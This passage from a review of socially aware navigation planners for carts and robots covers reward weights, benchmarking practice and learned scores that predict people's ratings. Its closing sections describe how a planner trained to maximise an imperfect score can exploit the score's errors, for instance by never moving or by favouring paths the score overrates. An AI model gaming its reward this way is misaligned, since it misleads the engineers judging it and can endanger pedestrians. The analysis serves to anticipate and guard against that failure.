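| Keep the cart's path separate from pedestrians | Partly. The vehicle loses points for being close to people or in their likely path, but has no lane or side of its own. |
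| Signal intent with light and sound | No. The planner controls only speed and direction. |
| Change speed instead of swerving | Partly. Sharp turns lose points, but the stated reason is to make the path smoother. |
| Stop completely for a child | No. Every pedestrian is a circle with a radius of 30 cm. |

The planner mostly avoided people by changing speed. Its paths averaged 46.1 metres, close to the human drivers' 45.8. The comparison planners used model predictive control, which repeatedly works out the best-scoring path over the next few seconds. They steered around people more, and their paths averaged about 48 metres. Golchoubian and colleagues cite their survey only after reporting this difference, noting that people feel safer when a vehicle changes speed. The survey therefore supports the planner's behaviour, but they don't present it as the source of the reward. The model predictive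 control planners also penalised turning, so such a penalty doesn't guarantee that a vehicle will rarely swerve.

The reward also leaves out the direction of approach, although respondents worried most about a cart coming from behind. In one test run, the vehicle stopped for a pedestrian, set off again too early and entered their personal space from behind. The researchers suggest adding direction and passenger comfort in future work.

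The final planner collided in 2% or 3% of test runs (the paper gives both figures), compared with 5% for a version that ignored uncertainty in its predictions. With only about 60 test runs, these rates amount to one or two collisions compared with three. The final planner also spent more time within a metre of someone, 3.1% compared with 1.8%, though it kept slightly further from people during that time.

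The simulated pedestrians follow their recorded paths whatever the vehicle does, so they can't step aside, hesitate or get annoyed. The planner therefore can't learn to rely on people moving out of its way, which some of the survey's passengers said a cart shouldn't do. But the test also can't show how people would react to the vehicle.

### Who chose the weights?

Golchoubian and colleagues took the reward values from earlier research and adjusted them by hand. To see how much one of them mattered, they retrained the planner with different rewards for arriving:

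| Reward for arriving | Arrived | Collided | Ran out of time | Average time | Time within a metre of someone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 93% | 0% | 7% | 15.1 s | 2.2% |
| 10 | 95% | 3% | 2% | 14.6 s | 3.1% |
| 100 | 90% | 7% | 3% | 13.3 s | 4.3% |

A larger reward for arriving makes the vehicle faster but more dangerous, the same trade-off as in the small cost function. The choice of 10 over 1 was not based on any survey answer.

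Researchers agree little on how heavily to penalize a collision, even in simulation. *Socially Aware Crowd Navigation with Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) gives a vehicle 1 point for arriving and deducts 0.25 for a collision. The collision penalty is thus a quarter of the reward for arriving, whereas in the Waterloo planner it is twice that reward. The two formulas also differ in other ways, so this eightfold difference can't be read as a difference in how careful the vehicles are.

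Their formula also appears to contain a misprint. As published, the penalty for coming within 20 cm of someone is 0.1 plus half the gap in metres, so the penalty shrinks as the vehicle gets closer. A planner trained on that formula would be penalised less for a near miss of 1 cm than for one of 19 cm.

### How researchers judge planners

Francis and colleagues treat seven of their eight principles, including safety, comfort and politeness, as goals for a planner to optimise. The eighth, context, determines how much weight each goal gets. For example, a hospital robot bringing an emergency drug should prioritise arriving over politeness. But they say how best to weight several measures is still an open question.

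Francis and colleagues recommend testing first in simulation, with standard measures such as collisions, time, path length and distance to people, then surveying people with validated questions once the robot is reliable. They also recommend reporting how results vary as well as the averages, because an average can hide a few dangerous runs. They regard ratings from people who have experienced the robot as the gold standard, although these are expensive to collect and hard to reproduce.

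*A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking* (Chhetri, Torrejón and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers from 2020 to 2025 that proposed a navigation algorithm. Only 16 surveyed people who had been around the robot, and only six of those also tested somebody else's algorithm. Of the 69 papers that used numerical measures, 36 gave no reason for choosing them. Some papers combined several measures into a weighted average, always with arbitrary weights. The review covers only one database, but it suggests that most planners, like the Waterloo one, are tested without asking anyone how it felt to be near the robot.

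The choice of test runs can also make a planner look better than it is. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) reports social measures, such as distance to people, only for runs in which the robot reached its goal, on the grounds that collisions are counted elsewhere and would swamp the social results. But a planner that crashes in every dense crowd would then be scored socially only on the easy runs, and could get a better social score than one that gets through dense crowds with a few close passes.

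Simulated pedestrians behave only as their model specifies, so *RESONATE* (2026) offers a real-world testbed for comparing planners around real people. *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies*, by Pirk, Lee and colleagues, describes a fairly cheap way to run such tests. A person and a robot act out a short encounter, such as meeting head-on or at a blind corner, and the person immediately rates four or five statements from 1 to 5. In head-on meetings, a basic planner averaged 2.2, and a version also trained on 300 expert demonstrations averaged 4.3. With 20 runs of each, that difference is large enough to be useful to an engineer, but participants had been told that the robot was expected to yield and may have marked it down when it didn't.

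### Learning a score from human ratings

Surveying people after every change to the software is slow, so some researchers look for a calculation that can replace the surveys. *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025) compares measurements of robots' paths with participants' survey answers in eight real-world scenarios to find a small set of measurements that matches people's judgments.

In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) instead trained a neural network to predict people's ratings. They showed participants overhead videos of a robot moving through a room, along with a description of its task. Participants rated each path on a slider from "extremely bad" (0) to "extremely good" (1). The final dataset has 4,402 ratings from 22 people, mostly of simulated paths.

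On paths the network hadn't seen, its score, called SN26, had a correlation of 0.80 with people's ratings. The share of time the robot spent within 40 cm of someone had a correlation of only −0.32, and none of the other standard measures did much better. This weak correlation casts doubt on using time in personal space, one of the main social measures for the Waterloo planner, as a substitute for asking people. But the comparison favours SN26, because the network used most of the standard measures as inputs and learned how to combine them from the same people's ratings. It would be fairer to compare SN26 with a weighted sum of those measures, fitted to the same data.

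Unlike the Waterloo ratings, SN26's ratings reflect trade-offs between caution and delay, because raters saw complete paths with speeds and distances. When the task was to fetch a fire extinguisher, the slowest paths scored near zero and close passes lowered scores less. When the robot was carrying samples of a deadly virus, high speed and closeness lowered scores more. A similar dataset for carts could show how many seconds of delay people would accept for an extra half-metre of space.

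The existing dataset can't do that. The robots moved at up to 2 metres per second, less than half the Waterloo cart's top speed, in rooms no more than 10 metres across, and they carried no passengers. The raters were onlookers, so a delay or collision would not have affected them. The researchers also excluded people whose ratings were inconsistent or differed too much from the group's. This removes careless raters, but it could also remove a wheelchair user who has good reason to judge a narrow gap differently.

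### The risk of optimising a questionnaire score

Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues suggest that engineers could also use such a score to train planners, although they haven't done so. Training planners with the score is riskier than comparing them with it, because training pushes a planner toward the highest-scoring paths, including those that score highly only because the score is wrong.

SN26's score differs from people's ratings by 0.16 on average. Suppose people would rate each of 100 possible paths at 0.6, but the score ranges from 0.3 to 0.9 because of its errors. A planner that maximises the score will choose the path at 0.9, which is the one the score overrates most. The errors could be much larger for unusual paths that no one has rated, and training may well lead a planner to choose those paths.

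Onlookers rating an encounter can also miss what matters most to the person in the robot's path. In one of the blind-corner tests by Pirk and colleagues, the robot drove onto a participant's foot. The participant gave the encounter a bad rating, but an onlooker would hardly have noticed the contact. A planner trained only on onlookers' ratings might never learn to avoid such contact.

A mistake in scoring a questionnaire could affect how a cart drives. For meetings at a narrow doorway, Pirk and colleagues list the positive statement "It was clear what the robot wanted to do" among the negative ones, whose scores they reverse. Participants agreed with it strongly, with averages of 4.4 and 4.3 at the two doorways. The overall doorway scores of 1.9 and 1.7 match the individual answers only if this one was reversed. Without the reversal, they would be about 2.6 and 2.4. In a report, the mistake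 makes the robot look worse than it was, but a planner trained to maximise the score would be rewarded for making its intentions at doorways harder to understand.

A reward based on a correctly scored questionnaire can still favor the wrong behavior if the questionnaire covers only part of what people want. Respondents in the Waterloo survey felt safest when the cart stopped, so a cart rewarded only for perceived safety could score very well by never moving. Adding a reward for reaching the destination fixes this, but brings back the problem of deciding how much weight to give it.

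Engineers can limit the damage by making physical safety a constraint instead of part of the score, so that a high score can't make up for a path on which the cart couldn't stop in time. They can also test the finished planner with people whose ratings they didn't use for training, and ask them different questions. If the score has risen but these people like the cart no better than before, the planner is probably exploiting the score's errors.
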